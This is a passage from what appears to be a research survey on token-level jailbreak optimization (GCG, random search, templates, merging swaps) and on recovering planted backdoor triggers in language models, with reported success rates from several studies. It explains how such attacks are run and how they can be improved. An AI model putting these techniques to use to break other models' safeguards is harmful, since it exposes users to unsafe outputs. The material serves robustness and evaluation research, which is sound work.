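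This is only indirect evidence of a rough landscape. The placeholder is an unusual replacement, and some ordinary tokens might have done less damage. The test also examined prompts only at the end of a search. GCG reached these prompts by single swaps, so the loss must have fallen overall along the way. If nearly all of the tokens had to be right before any of them helped, an almost finished prompt would have no lower a loss than a random one, and the loss would give a search by single swaps little guidance.

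A second test by the same researchers suggests that some of the dependence between tokens has little to do with their order. When they randomly shuffled the tokens of each prompt, the output changed less for the optimized prompt than for the ordinary one in every pair on all seven Pythia models, and in 97% of pairs on Phi-2. On Mistral the optimized prompt's output usually changed more, and on Vicuna there was no significant difference. On some models, then, the tokens of an optimized prompt may all have to be present without each needing a particular position, unlike the words in "New York", whose order also matters.

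Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, report apparent evidence of smoothness. They attacked reward models, which score the steps of a mathematical solution, by optimizing tokens to get high scores for flawed reasoning. Then they varied the token sequences and plotted the scores as a surface. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the volume under the surface was 2.2 times as large for 100 optimized tokens as for 100 random ones. They interpret this as a wide peak, where small changes to the tokens lower the score only a little.

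But a peak can have a large volume because it is high rather than wide. The optimized tokens raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95, so the volume would have grown even if the peak were no wider. Tiwari and colleagues also don't say whether their variations were token swaps. Since they optimized a relaxation, the surface may describe mixtures of tokens. The loss can change smoothly across such mixtures even if it jumps from one real token to the next.

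### Different runs, different endings

A rough landscape should make the result of a search depend on where it starts and on chance. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG three times from each of two starting prompts, for 50 directions in Gemma 2 2B that were mostly hard to activate. Runs from the same prompt differed only in which swaps GCG happened to test. The median gap between the best and worst of these three runs was 20% of the highest activation that ordinary text had produced.

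The starting point also mattered. Starting from text written by a language model led to higher activations than starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons. Melamed and colleagues found that starting from a prompt suggested by GPT-4 gave a closer match than starting from arbitrary tokens on 90 of 100 prompts. GPT-4's suggestions alone were about as good as GCG's results from arbitrary tokens, so GCG could improve a good starting prompt but often couldn't find one from arbitrary tokens.

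Local optima would explain these differences, but so would a search that overlooks good swaps. In the Gemma experiments, GCG tested only 32 swaps per step. A run could therefore stop improving because it tested none of the prompt's better neighbours, even if there were many.

The same researchers tried to smooth the landscape by penalizing improbable text. They reasoned that narrow local optima occur mostly in gibberish, so the penalty would keep the search away from them. They tried four penalty strengths, and the stronger ones led to lower activations across the whole set. Either the local optima weren't confined to gibberish or the penalty also kept the search away from good prompts.

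### Many short runs or one long run

If searches get stuck, an attacker may do better to start several than to prolong one. Suppose each run has a 20% chance of reaching a working suffix before it gets stuck. Ten independent runs have an 89% chance of at least one success. A single run ten times as long still has a 20% chance, unless it can escape the point where it got stuck. But if runs improve slowly and steadily, splitting the budget stops all of them too early.

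*Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei et al., 2026) compared one long run of GCG with several shorter ones on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The baseline ran GCG for 500 steps, with 128 tests per step, to find one suffix that would work for many requests. The alternative divided the same number of steps among ten runs of 30 steps each, then continued four of the resulting suffixes for another 50 steps each and picked the best of all 14 results. The attack success rate rose from 43.7% to 78.7%.

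Part of this gain came from how they picked suffixes. Their rule considers the average loss, how many requests a suffix handles well, and how it does on the hardest ones. The success rate was 55.0% when they used only the average loss for the final choice, and 65.2% when they used only the average loss to choose the four suffixes to continue. They don't report the success rate with only the average loss for both choices, which would isolate the effect of dividing up the steps.

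In another experiment they varied the number of initial runs, kept the total at 500 steps, and judged the results by how well the suffixes worked on seven other models. Several runs did better than one with all three versions of GCG they tried, and the best number was often around ten. More than that sometimes gave worse results, perhaps because too few steps remained for the second stage. This is better evidence for breadth, although more runs also provide more finished suffixes to choose from. Success on other models is also an indirect measure of how well a search lowered the loss on the model it attacked.

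Some of the reported results should be read with caution. Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop in search time from 471 to 195 minutes to the staged search, but the same number of steps, with the same computation per step, should take about as long. When they repeated the comparison with suffixes optimized on a second model, GCG improved from 70.5% to 81.0%, but a note still attached to those results labels all their standard deviations as placeholders.

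### Changing several tokens at once

Another way to handle interaction between token swaps is to change several tokens at once. In *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Jia, Pang and colleagues (2025) test single swaps as GCG does and rank them by their actual loss. They then add the second-best swap to the best one, then the third-best, and so on, compute the loss of each combination, and keep the one with the lowest loss.

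On the same Llama 2 model, with at most 1,000 steps per request, merging raised the success rate from 54% to 72% and cut the average number of steps from 510 to 418. Each step took less than 2% longer because only a few combinations needed testing.

Merging can't find a pair of swaps like "New" and "York", because each raises the loss on its own and would rank too low to be merged. It works when swaps that help separately also help together. The gain from merging therefore suggests that, at many steps, several good swaps at different positions interact only weakly. If each swap unpredictably changed the effects of all the others, merging would not give this gain.

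A longer suffix has more room for tokens that help, but it can also make the search less successful. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024), random search was used to find suffixes that make Gemma-7B begin its reply with "Sure". Beyond 25 tokens, the search reached lower probabilities on average. The paper attributes this to the complex loss landscape. The linear estimate can't have been the cause, because random search doesn't use gradients. But the longer suffixes may have needed more than the 1,000 iterations each search ran for, or the additional random tokens may have given them a worse start.

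### What exact scores would leave unsolved

When the loss stops falling, the search may have missed a swap that would still lower it, or the suffix may be a local optimum. More accurate scores help only in the first case.

An attacker can test all 640,000 neighbours of the suffix to find out whether the search missed one with a lower loss or none exists. This takes too much computation to do at every step but is feasible once. If no neighbour has a lower loss, the attacker has to change several tokens together, accept a swap that temporarily raises the loss, or start again from a different suffix.

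*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) includes an attack that computed the exact loss for each candidate token. It went through the attack tokens one at a time, tried every token in the vocabulary at each position, and kept the one with the lowest loss. The aim was to make the model produce an arbitrary sequence of tokens. With this method, each attack token could control far less than one output token.

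The ratio of output tokens the attacker controls to attack tokens couldn't be more than one. There are $V^a$ ways to choose $a$ attack tokens. If the model gives one fixed output for each, the attacker can produce at most $V^a$ different outputs, which is the number of sequences of $a$ tokens. The measured ratio was well below one, even without any error in the scores. Choosing the tokens one at a time may have missed combinations that would have worked, or most targets may have had no such combination. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody knew in advance whether a working prompt existed.

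With exact scores, a search could always make the best single swap, but it would then be deterministic (again barring ties), so every run from the same suffix would end at the same local optimum. GCG's repeated runs can end in different places because it randomly chooses which swaps to test. An attacker with exact scores would need another source of variety, such as starting each run from a different suffix.

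## What the gradient adds over random candidates

GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist token swaps, then chooses among them by their actual loss. An attacker could instead choose the shortlist at random and skip the backward pass. The resulting drop in search performance measures what the gradient contributes.

### Fourteen methods with equal computation

Ben-Tov and Sharif used their toolbox to compare 14 search methods on four open models released between 2024 and 2026. They ran each method on the same 15 harmful requests from three random starts, with computation limited to roughly that of one original GCG run. For every combination of model, request and start, they ranked the methods by the lowest target loss reached, then averaged the ranks.

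The best method was PAL, a 2024 method for attacking models whose weights the attacker can't read. It normally takes its gradients from a second, open model. In this benchmark it took them from the target itself, which made it a variant of GCG with a few changes to how it samples candidates. RAL is a version of PAL that replaces the gradient with random numbers. MAC is GCG with momentum added.

| Method | What the gradient does | Tests per step | Average rank |
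|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | Shortlists swaps | 128 | about 3 |
| MAC | Shortlists swaps, with momentum | 256 | about 3.5 |
| GCG | Shortlists swaps | 512 | about 4.5 |
| RAL | Nothing | 32 | about 5 |
| HotFlip | Chooses the swap | none | last |

In Ben-Tov and Sharif's statistical test, two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are more than 1.48 apart. PAL was significantly better than both RAL and GCG, but GCG and RAL did not differ significantly. The threshold may be too low, because the test treats three runs on the same model and request as independent. A higher threshold would be most likely to change the result for PAL and GCG, whose ranks are only just more than 1.48 apart.

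RAL tests swaps without using a gradient, while HotFlip chooses them from the gradient alone. HotFlip ranked significantly below every other method, although the computation for one GCG run is enough for tens of thousands of HotFlip steps. So the search depends much more on measuring actual losses than on the gradient. However, HotFlip has the further handicap that it makes the same swap whenever it returns to the same prompt, so it can keep cycling through the same prompts.

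The relaxation methods PEZ and GBDA, which use a gradient for every update, also ranked well below RAL.

RAL was the best of the gradient-free methods, ahead of two others that also test random changes. The random search from *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* replaces blocks of up to four neighbouring tokens. The query-based search that Hayase and colleagues published in 2024 keeps the 128 best suffixes found so far and tests random single swaps on them, 1,024 at a time in this benchmark and 8,192 in the original version. None of the three uses a gradient, so the differences in their results come from how they allocate their tests.

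PAL tests 128 swaps per step and RAL tests 32, so with the same computation RAL takes about four times as many steps. This difference makes it harder to attribute the gap between them to the gradient. The benchmark doesn't include RAL with 128 tests per step or PAL with 32.

The results held up fairly well with less computation, and PAL ranked first at every limit tried, down to a thirtieth of the full one. The ranking also mostly carried over to models that turn text into vectors for search engines, where the aim was to make a planted passage appear in the results for chosen queries. The top three methods there, PAL (2.31), MAC (2.48) and GCG (3.14), all used gradients. But adding momentum to PAL, to make better use of the gradient, improved its average rank on the jailbreak benchmark only from 3.49 to 3.26, well within the margin of error.

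### Why random candidates can keep up

A rough calculation shows how RAL could match GCG even if the gradient is useful. The limit on computation pays for about 256,000 tests, which is 500 steps of GCG, 2,000 of PAL or 8,000 of RAL. Suppose that 1% of all swaps would lower the loss early in the search and only 0.01% late in the search. Suppose also that these helpful swaps are three times as common in a gradient shortlist as in the whole vocabulary, and that a method keeps its current suffix if no tested swap helps. If each method spent its whole budget at one stage, the expected number of steps that lower the loss would be:

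| Method | Early (1% of swaps help) | Late (0.01% of swaps help) |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 500 | 71 |
| PAL | 1,960 | 75 |
| RAL | 2,200 | 26 |

Early in the search, GCG wastes most of its tests, because a typical step tests about 15 helpful swaps but makes only one of them. RAL finds a helpful swap in just over a quarter of its steps, but it takes 16 times as many steps as GCG. Late in the search, helpful swaps are so rare that few steps find one. Improvements then depend almost entirely on how many of the tested swaps are helpful, so the gradient roughly triples their number.

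The percentages are invented, and the table ignores the size of each improvement. GCG picks the best of its 15 helpful swaps, so it should gain more per step than RAL. PAL's lead even at the smallest budget suggests that the gradient helps from early on. But the calculation shows how a method can compensate for not having the gradient by taking more, smaller steps.

### Changing only the candidates

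A cleaner experiment would keep the number of tests and steps the same and change only the shortlist. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets et al., 2025) did this with GCG. The attacks targeted models trained to ignore instructions hidden in documents and tried to make them print a single harmless word. One version used GCG's original settings, and the other replaced the gradient shortlist with 256 random tokens at each position. Both started from the same suffix.

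On 50 examples, the versions with and without the gradient reached almost the same loss. With one run per example, the best loss averaged 0.7 higher with the gradient than without it. When Pandya and colleagues averaged several runs per example, up to five, the difference shrank to about 0.2 and favoured the gradient.

Individual runs differed far more than the averages did. With one run per example, the standard deviation of the difference between the two versions was 8.4, enough to change the target's probability by a factor of more than 4,000. Averaging more runs reduced the standard deviation to 2.5. A researcher who compared the two versions once on a few examples could easily conclude that either one was much better.

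The experiment can't rule out a modest benefit. With 50 examples and a standard deviation of 2.5, the 95% margin of error is about 0.7. The gradient's average effect could therefore range from raising the loss by 0.5 to lowering it by 0.9, which would make the target about two and a half times as probable.

The setting was also unfavourable to the gradient in two ways. GCG almost always failed against one of the defences, and a gradient may contain less information about a model on which the search makes little progress. The search also tested many swaps per step, which makes the gradient's shortlist less useful. If 1% of swaps are helpful, 512 randomly chosen swaps will include at least one helpful one more than 99% of the time.

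The gradient looks much more useful in *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), but the comparison is less even. The attack tried to make Wikipedia passages harder for a model to predict by changing up to 30% of their tokens. For each token, it used the gradient to shortlist 50 replacements, tested them all and kept the one that raised the loss most. The control put one random token in each position that the attack had changed. For the smallest GPT-2 model, the average loss per token was 3.92 on the original text, 8.52 with random replacements and 11.03 with the attack. The attack also raised the loss more than the control did on three larger GPT-2 models and two Qwen2.5 models.

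The attack had two advantages over the control, since it used a gradient and also picked the best of 50 tested tokens. Chan and colleagues helped separate these in a further experiment that varied the size of the shortlist. With a shortlist of one token, the loss on GPT-2 was 8.91, only 0.4 above the random control, while the full attack was 2.5 above it. Most of the advantage therefore appeared only when the attack could test several candidates.

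This split is approximate because the attack rejects any replacement that doesn't raise the loss, so it may have changed fewer tokens when it had only one candidate for each. The best of 50 random tokens might also have done nearly as much damage as the best of 50 chosen by gradient, but the study didn't test this. The task differs from a jailbreak too, because almost any random token makes a text harder to predict, while few swaps make a refusing model more likely to comply.

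### An approximate gradient works about as well

If GCG needs only a rough shortlist, it should also work with an inaccurate gradient. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni et al., 2026) tested this by predicting the gradient instead of computing it. It used prompts from earlier GCG runs to fit a linear formula that estimates the gradient from the vectors in a middle layer of the model. With this formula, GCG needed no backward passes, but it still chose among the candidates by their actual loss.

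Over 25 steps, the success rates on 320 requests from HarmBench were close:

| Model | Exact gradient | Predicted gradient | Random suffix, no search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.4% | 50.9% | 5.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 17.2% | 19.4% | 8.1% |

On Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model, both versions of the attack almost always failed, with success rates of 5.0% and 4.4%.

The predictions were probably far from exact. In a related experiment on Qwen2.5-3B, where the attack changed the input vectors directly, Ciosek and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 between predicted and exact gradients. The gradients' signs matched in 59% to 65% of entries, compared with 50% for guessing.

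One explanation is that the gradient's general direction is enough to produce a useful shortlist. Another is that the shortlist hardly matters, and the attack would have worked with random candidates. The random suffixes in the last column don't show which is right because they involve no search. As Ciosek and colleagues point out, this control is not the same as GCG with random candidates.

The predicted gradients made the attack 1.5 to 3 times as fast. This is surprising if each step tested hundreds of candidates, as in the original GCG, because the backward pass is then only a small part of the computation. Some of the gain may come from other parts of the implementation.

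### Searches that never had a gradient

Some of the most successful attacks of 2024 used no gradients. The random search in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* keeps a random change to its 25-token suffix if it raises the probability that the reply begins with a chosen word, such as "Sure". The search needs only output probabilities, so it also worked on commercial models that reveal some of them, including GPT-4o. One run takes at most 10,000 iterations, while a GCG run tests 256,000 suffixes.

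These attacks didn't rely on random search alone, because they also put the request inside a long, hand-written template. Success rates on 50 requests, with GPT-4 as the judge, show how much each part added:

| Model | Template alone | With random search | With a better starting suffix as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |

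The better starting suffix was one that random search had already found for an easier request. On Llama 2, starting from it raised the success rate as much as the search itself did. GCG, which is guided by gradients, had reached 54% on the same model and requests without the template, about the same as random search with it. These results don't show how well GCG would have done with the template, or random search without it.

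The template's contribution also depends on the model. When Ben-Tov and Sharif put a meaningless, unoptimized suffix into the same template on Gemma 3 12B, a 2025 model, their judge gave the replies an average harmfulness score of 72%, compared with 2% without the template. Optimizing the suffix inside the template added at most about six points when the search used one request at a time.

The result on Zephyr R2D2, the model trained to resist GCG, is weak evidence that random candidates are better than gradient-chosen ones. The attack succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 6% for GCG on a different set of requests. But the usual template with random search and a better starting suffix reached only 12%. A different template, which contained an example of a model complying with a harmful request, reached 90% before any search began, and random search added the last ten points. R2D2's training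 had covered one form of attack, a request followed by an optimized suffix, and the attack got past it mainly by changing the form of the prompt.

In *Functional Homotopy*, Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) concluded from their tests that token gradients are only marginally better than random token selection. They used gradients on the model's weights instead. Unlike tokens, weights can change by tiny amounts, so the gradient is accurate for each step. They gradually retrained a copy of the model to comply with harmful requests and saved the intermediate versions. The attack first found a suffix for the most compliant version, where this is easy, then used each suffix as the starting point for the next, stricter version until it reached the original model. At every stage, it chose among random token swaps by measuring their actual loss.

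Wang and colleagues report success rates 20% to 30% higher than those of existing methods on models such as Llama 2 and Llama 3. As with the template attacks, starting from a good suffix seems to have helped more than computing a gradient for each swap.

*On the Hardness of Junking LLMs* (2026) uses a deliberately basic random search, which goes through the prompt positions in order, tries random tokens at each and keeps the best. The paper argues that if even this search can elicit a behaviour, prompts that elicit it must be easy to find. A gradient method would succeed on such a target too, so comparing success rates would reveal little about what the gradient adds.

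### A weak filter that saves tests

The evidence is consistent with the gradient acting as a weak filter. It makes helpful swaps somewhat more common among the candidates, so the search needs fewer tests to find one. It doesn't identify the best swap, which is why HotFlip does so badly without tests. The concordance of only 0.044 between predicted and true rankings within a shortlist also fits this explanation.

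Other information can narrow the choice of tokens much more than gradients can. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* also describes a competition to find secret trigger phrases that the organizers had trained into five copies of Llama 2. The researchers guessed that this training had changed the embeddings of the trigger tokens more than those of most other tokens. By comparing embeddings across the five models, they cut the vocabulary from 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62 for four models, and to 480 for the fifth. Random search over the remaining tokens was enough to win, and adding gradient guidance for some models improved the result only slightly.

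A weak filter can still be worth using if it takes little computation. Computing a gradient takes about as much as three forward passes. For a method that tests 32 swaps per step, this adds about 9% to the computation, so the gradient is worth computing if helpful swaps are at least 9% more common in its shortlist than in the whole vocabulary. With 512 tests per step, 0.6% is enough. An attacker who has the weights therefore has little reason to leave the gradient out unless memory is limited, since a backward pass needs more memory than a forward pass. An attacker who sees only output probabilities can't compute the gradient, but can make up for the lack of a weak filter by testing more swaps.

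## Tests in which a working prompt is known to exist

If an attack on an aligned model fails, either the search was weak or the model was robust. To tell which, researchers can make sure that a working prompt exists and then run the attack without revealing it. The attack passes if it finds any prompt that produces the chosen output, even if it isn't the one the researchers know about. A search through every possible prompt would always pass, so if the attack fails, the search was weak.

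In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues built a test in which a working prompt was known to exist, after two leading attacks had mostly failed on Vicuna. Each attack placed 30 tokens after the user's question. ARCA, which shortlists tokens with an averaged gradient, made Vicuna produce a chosen toxic phrase in 8% of attempts, and GBDA, which optimizes a continuous relaxation of the tokens, did so in 1%.

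### Rare outputs found by brute force

Brute force is unlikely to find a prompt for an output chosen in advance, so Carlini and colleagues started with the prompts instead. They took a piece of text from Wikipedia, put up to a million different random token sequences in front of it, and recorded which token GPT-2 produced next each time.

GPT-2, for example, almost always follows "Barack" with "Obama". But if "The first name [" comes before "Barack", the model is likely to close the bracket instead. Researchers can then use the closing bracket as the target. The attack has to find tokens to put before "Barack" that make GPT-2 produce it, and the researchers already know that such tokens exist.

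They chose targets that GPT-2 produced about once in a million times. Across eight sets of tests, they varied the length of the target and gave the attack 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens to work with. They also repeated the tests with more tokens than the known solution needed. The average pass rates were:

| Tokens available to the attack | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| As many as in the known solution | 11.1% | 3.1% |
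| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

GPT-2 had no safety training that could have caused these failures. In the earlier experiment with toxic phrases, ARCA succeeded on GPT-2 in 84% of attempts when its tokens came after the question. The new targets were harder mainly because few prompts produce them.

A search could still have found working prompts, though. If one random sequence in a million works, an attacker who tests 256,000 random sequences, as many as a full GCG run tests, has about a 23% chance of finding one that works. An attack with the same budget and a useful gradient should succeed more often.

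The pass rates don't show how often the same attacks would miss a jailbreak that exists, because prompts that jailbreak a given model may be much more common or much rarer than one in a million.

### The same kind of model attacked through images

Carlini and colleagues also attacked four models that accept images as well as text. They started from a random image and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent, for at most 500 steps, to make the model begin its reply with a toxic phrase. The attack succeeded on all four models in every conversation tested. The pixel changes were small, with an average length of 0.86 for LLaVA and 2.5 to 3.9 for the other models.

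Two of the four models were versions of MiniGPT-4, which turns an image into vectors and feeds them to Vicuna in place of token embeddings. MiniGPT-4's developers left Vicuna's weights unchanged when they added image input, so the same weights resisted most attacks through tokens but none through images. This suggests that Vicuna's safety training wasn't what stopped the token attacks.

Like other attacks on continuous inputs, the image attacks don't prove that an attacker could do the same with tokens. Carlini and colleagues therefore only conjectured that a better attack on text "may be able to induce harmful output in an otherwise aligned language model". They based this on the success of the image attacks and on the failure of the text attacks to find prompts known to exist.

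GCG appeared a month later and made Vicuna-7B reproduce 88% of the harmful strings in one benchmark. The conjecture was therefore right for that model, and the earlier attacks had failed to find working prompts that existed.

### GCG on problems with a known answer

Carlini and colleagues wrote that future attacks should at least pass their tests. Nobody seems to have published results for GCG on those tests, but researchers have since run it on other problems with a known answer.

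Skapars and colleagues tested GCG, ARCA and PEZ alongside their own method for recovering a small model's input from its output. Every output came from a real input, so a correct answer always existed. In one version of the task, the methods saw the model's scores for every possible next token. In the other, they saw only 25 tokens of generated text. The researchers set the number of steps so that GCG and ARCA could run for about as long as the other searches. The methods recovered these shares of inputs exactly:

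| Method | From all scores | From text only |
|---|---|---|
| Skapars and colleagues' relaxation | 79.5% | 3.6% |
| PEZ | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| GCG | 11.8% | 1.7% |
| ARCA | 10.1% | 1.6% |

The results from all scores are clear evidence of weak search. In these experiments, only the original input reproduced the scores exactly, so the loss was lowest only at the right answer. Another method found most of the inputs that GCG missed. GCG put 29% of tokens in the right positions, which suggests it often got part of an input right and then stalled.

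The results from text are harder to interpret. Different inputs can lead to the same 25 tokens, so a search might find an input other than the original that produces the right text, and still count as a failure. A jailbreak is more like the text task, because any prompt that works is good enough.

In *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026) used models so small that they could test every prompt. The vocabulary had two tokens, 0 and 1, and prompts were six tokens long, which gives 64 possible prompts. They ran GCG from ten random starts for each goal and looked up where each run's final prompt ranked among the 64.

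GCG always found the best prompt on one model when the goal was to make the output resemble a chosen pattern. This model had learned from sequences of independent tokens, like tosses of a biased coin, so only the number of 0s and 1s in a prompt matters. Whether a swap helps or hurts therefore doesn't depend on the other swaps.

The other model was trained on sequences in which each token depended on the one before. On the same kind of goal, GCG's average rank was between 5 and 16, depending on the pattern. Interaction between neighbouring tokens may explain the difference. Suppose the attacker wants output that alternates between 0 and 1, and the best prompt also alternates. The prompt 010010 has one repetition, in the middle. Changing either of the two middle tokens only moves the repetition, and changing any other token adds more. The attacker has to change three tokens to get 010101, and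 the first two changes bring no improvement.

These tests used a reduced form of GCG that tested a swap only if the gradient favoured it and stopped when no tested swap helped. Some runs may therefore have stopped because the gradient wrongly ruled out a good swap. But each run had at most 63 other prompts, and testing them all would have guaranteed finding the best one.

*Claudini* (2026) describes token-forcing experiments with random targets. An instruction to repeat the target was known to work, but almost no search found it.

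### Planted triggers in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

Another way to guarantee that a working prompt exists is to train one into the model. Researchers call such a prompt a trigger, and the hidden behaviour it activates a backdoor or trojan.

*Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) describes a contest that used two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. The organizers had trained each model to produce 100 harmful strings, called payloads, each in response to ten planted triggers. Contestants received all the payloads, the triggers for 20 of them, and the model's weights from before and after the organizers added the triggers. They had to find each model's other 800 triggers.

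Straznickas and colleagues won the track for the smaller model and used GCG to produce every payload, but no team identified the planted triggers. The contest measured recovery by how much the wording of the submitted triggers overlapped with the real ones. No team scored above 17%, and random text scored 14% to 16%.

The search missed the planted triggers mainly because they weren't the best prompts for their payloads. When Straznickas and colleagues started GCG at a planted trigger, it stayed there only about a third of the time. In the other cases it found a nearby prompt that made the payload more probable. A search that minimizes the loss would therefore tend to move away from most planted triggers even if it came across them. The search did find prompts that worked, so missing the planted trigger was not a search failure in the sense of Carlini and colleagues' test.

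The contest also provides a warning about failed attacks. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, compared several methods on the smaller model. Both scores in this table measure overlap in wording, with the planted triggers in one column and with the payloads in the other:

| Method | Match with planted triggers | Match with payloads |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 10.5% | 5.2% |
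| GBDA | 11.6% | 5.6% |
| GCG, published code | 10.9% | 6.8% |
| ARCA | 7.7% | 35.8% |
| GCG, winning team | 16.7% | 98.7% |

The organizers had trained the model to resist GCG and PEZ, and the published GCG code almost never produced the payloads. The winning team overcame this training with the same basic algorithm, so a researcher who tried only the published code might have wrongly concluded that the model was robust.

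Part of the improvement came from better settings, which cut the average time to produce a payload from 120 seconds to 17. The team also changed the loss. The usual target loss adds up the losses of all the target tokens, but a model that always outputs its most probable token goes wrong as soon as one target token isn't the most probable. Straznickas and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the least probable tokens, using a function called mellowmax:

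$$
\mathcal{L}_{\omega} = \frac{1}{\omega}\log\left(\frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} e^{\omega \ell_i}\right),
$$

where $\ell_i$ is the negative log-probability of target token $i$, $H$ is the number of target tokens, and a larger $\omega$ puts more weight on the worst token.

Suppose one prompt gives three target tokens probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.3, and another gives each of them 0.6. The usual loss is 1.22 for the first prompt and 1.53 for the second, so the attack selects the first. But the first prompt may fail at the last token, while the second is certain to produce the whole target, since no other token can have a probability above 0.4. With $\omega = 1$, the mellowmax losses are 0.58 and 0.51, so the attack selects the second prompt.

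A third improvement was to start GCG from a known trigger for a different payload, which an ordinary attacker wouldn't have. The team found that this made GCG much faster, and it sometimes reached the new payload in one to three steps. They were surprised that the linear estimate was accurate enough for this, and suggested that the training might have linked the triggers inside the model.

Gradients weren't essential in this contest either. Maloyan and colleagues report that even simple evolutionary searches, which use only the model's outputs, could find prompts that produced the payloads.

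### Universal backdoors in five Llama 2 models

For a 2024 contest, Rando, Croce and colleagues (*Competition Report*, 2024) trained five copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests unless a secret trigger phrase came at the end. Each copy had its own phrase, which worked with any request. Contestants submitted suffixes of 5 to 15 tokens, and a separate model scored the replies, giving lower scores to more harmful ones.

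The organizers received 12 submissions. The average scores, summed over the five models, were 12.0 with no suffix, −37.7 with the planted phrases and −33.4 for the winning team. On one model, all 12 teams missed a far more effective suffix: the planted phrase scored −12.0, but the best submission reached only −7.0.

The second-placed team recovered one planted phrase exactly and another except for its final punctuation mark, without using token gradients to find the pieces of a phrase or put them in order. Like the winners, the team compared token embeddings across the five models to find likely trigger tokens. For one model, it found only some of the pieces and guessed the rest by completing an English phrase. It then ordered the pieces by comparing how the models represented each sequence, rather than by generating and scoring replies.

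The contestants could use these shortcuts only because they had five models trained from the same starting point. Rando and colleagues note that a defender is unlikely to have such a set in practice.

Gradients did help some teams. The third-placed team combined an evolutionary search with GCG, and the GCG steps brought its largest improvements. The winners used gradients on two of the models, and on one of these they found a suffix that beat the planted phrase. The suffix shared no tokens with that phrase, so the model had an effective trigger that nobody had intended to plant. One other team beat the planted phrase on this model, but no team did so on the other four models.

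### Recovering the planted trigger itself

Later studies have also found unintended triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger produced harmful replies in models with backdoors. These extra triggers make an attacker's task easier because there are more prompts to find, but they make the planted trigger harder to identify because a low loss isn't enough to distinguish it from the others.

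Methods designed to recover planted phrases use additional information. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors, in which a planted phrase makes a model put texts in the wrong category. Their search starts with promising single tokens and extends them one token at a time. Many phrases can change the category for ordinary reasons, as "a wonderful film" would in a film review. To avoid these, the search disfavours candidates whose internal vectors in the model are too similar to those of normal texts in the target category. Li and colleagues report that this reliably recovered the planted phrases.

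*CSO-LLM* (2026) reports similar success with a discrete search, which did far better than the alternatives on a three-token trigger. One alternative, the gradient-guided trigger search by Wallace and colleagues, could recover a single-token trigger only in some configurations.

The approach has also worked on newer and larger models. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) tested it on Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with up to 12 billion parameters. For a three-token trigger, the approach scored 24 to 30 out of 30, compared with 7 to 19 for a baseline. Both methods always found a one-token trigger, so a test with very short triggers can make a weak search look strong.

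Skapars and colleagues also recovered six planted triggers from a public benchmark model in fewer than 1,000 steps, in experiments they describe as preliminary. They found the exact triggers trained into the model, rather than other prompts that also worked.

### Estimating whether an unfound prompt exists

Tests with known answers can also help to interpret a failed search when nobody knows whether a working prompt exists. Skapars and colleagues suggest using them this way when someone accuses a model of having produced a harmful text. Their method finds about 90% of random four-token inputs within 1,000 steps. If it fails to find a four-token input that produces the text, they conclude with 90% confidence that none exists.

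This conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the prior probability that such an input exists also matters. A failed search lowers a 50% chance to 9%, but a 99% chance only to 91%.

By the same calculation, a failed attack is stronger evidence that no working prompt exists when the attack is better at finding them. Suppose the payload scores for the two versions of GCG in the 2023 contest were their chances of finding a working prompt when one exists. If the chance that a prompt exists starts at 50%, a failed attack with the published code would lower it to 48%, while a failed attack with the winning team's version would lower it to about 1%.

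The existing tests don't measure what an attacker or developer would need to know about jailbreaks, which is how often a search finds a prompt that makes an aligned chat model comply with a harmful request when such a prompt exists. Carlini and colleagues' test used GPT-2 and harmless outputs, Skapars and colleagues and Baker and colleagues used small models, and the contests used triggers that the organizers had trained into the models. If a search fails these tests, it is weak, but its failure doesn't make it more likely that a particular aligned model has a harmful prompt to find. Even a search that passes could still miss jailbreaks that are rarer or have less effect on the loss until most of their tokens are in place.

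## The case that aligned models are robust to token changes

Some models resist attacks that quickly succeed on others, and developers can train a model to resist them better. Weak search alone doesn't easily explain these differences, because the attacker faces the same gap between gradients and token swaps with every model. But the evidence supports some meanings of "robust" much better than others.

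### Nonexistent, rare or expensive

The strongest claim is that no sequence of tokens makes the model produce the unwanted behaviour. A weaker claim is that such prompts exist but are rare. Or they may be common but take too much computation to find.

Although one working prompt would disprove the claim that a model has no adversarial prompt for a given request, a failed search can't prove it, because the attacker would have to test all $10^{90}$ suffixes of 20 tokens and then all the longer ones.

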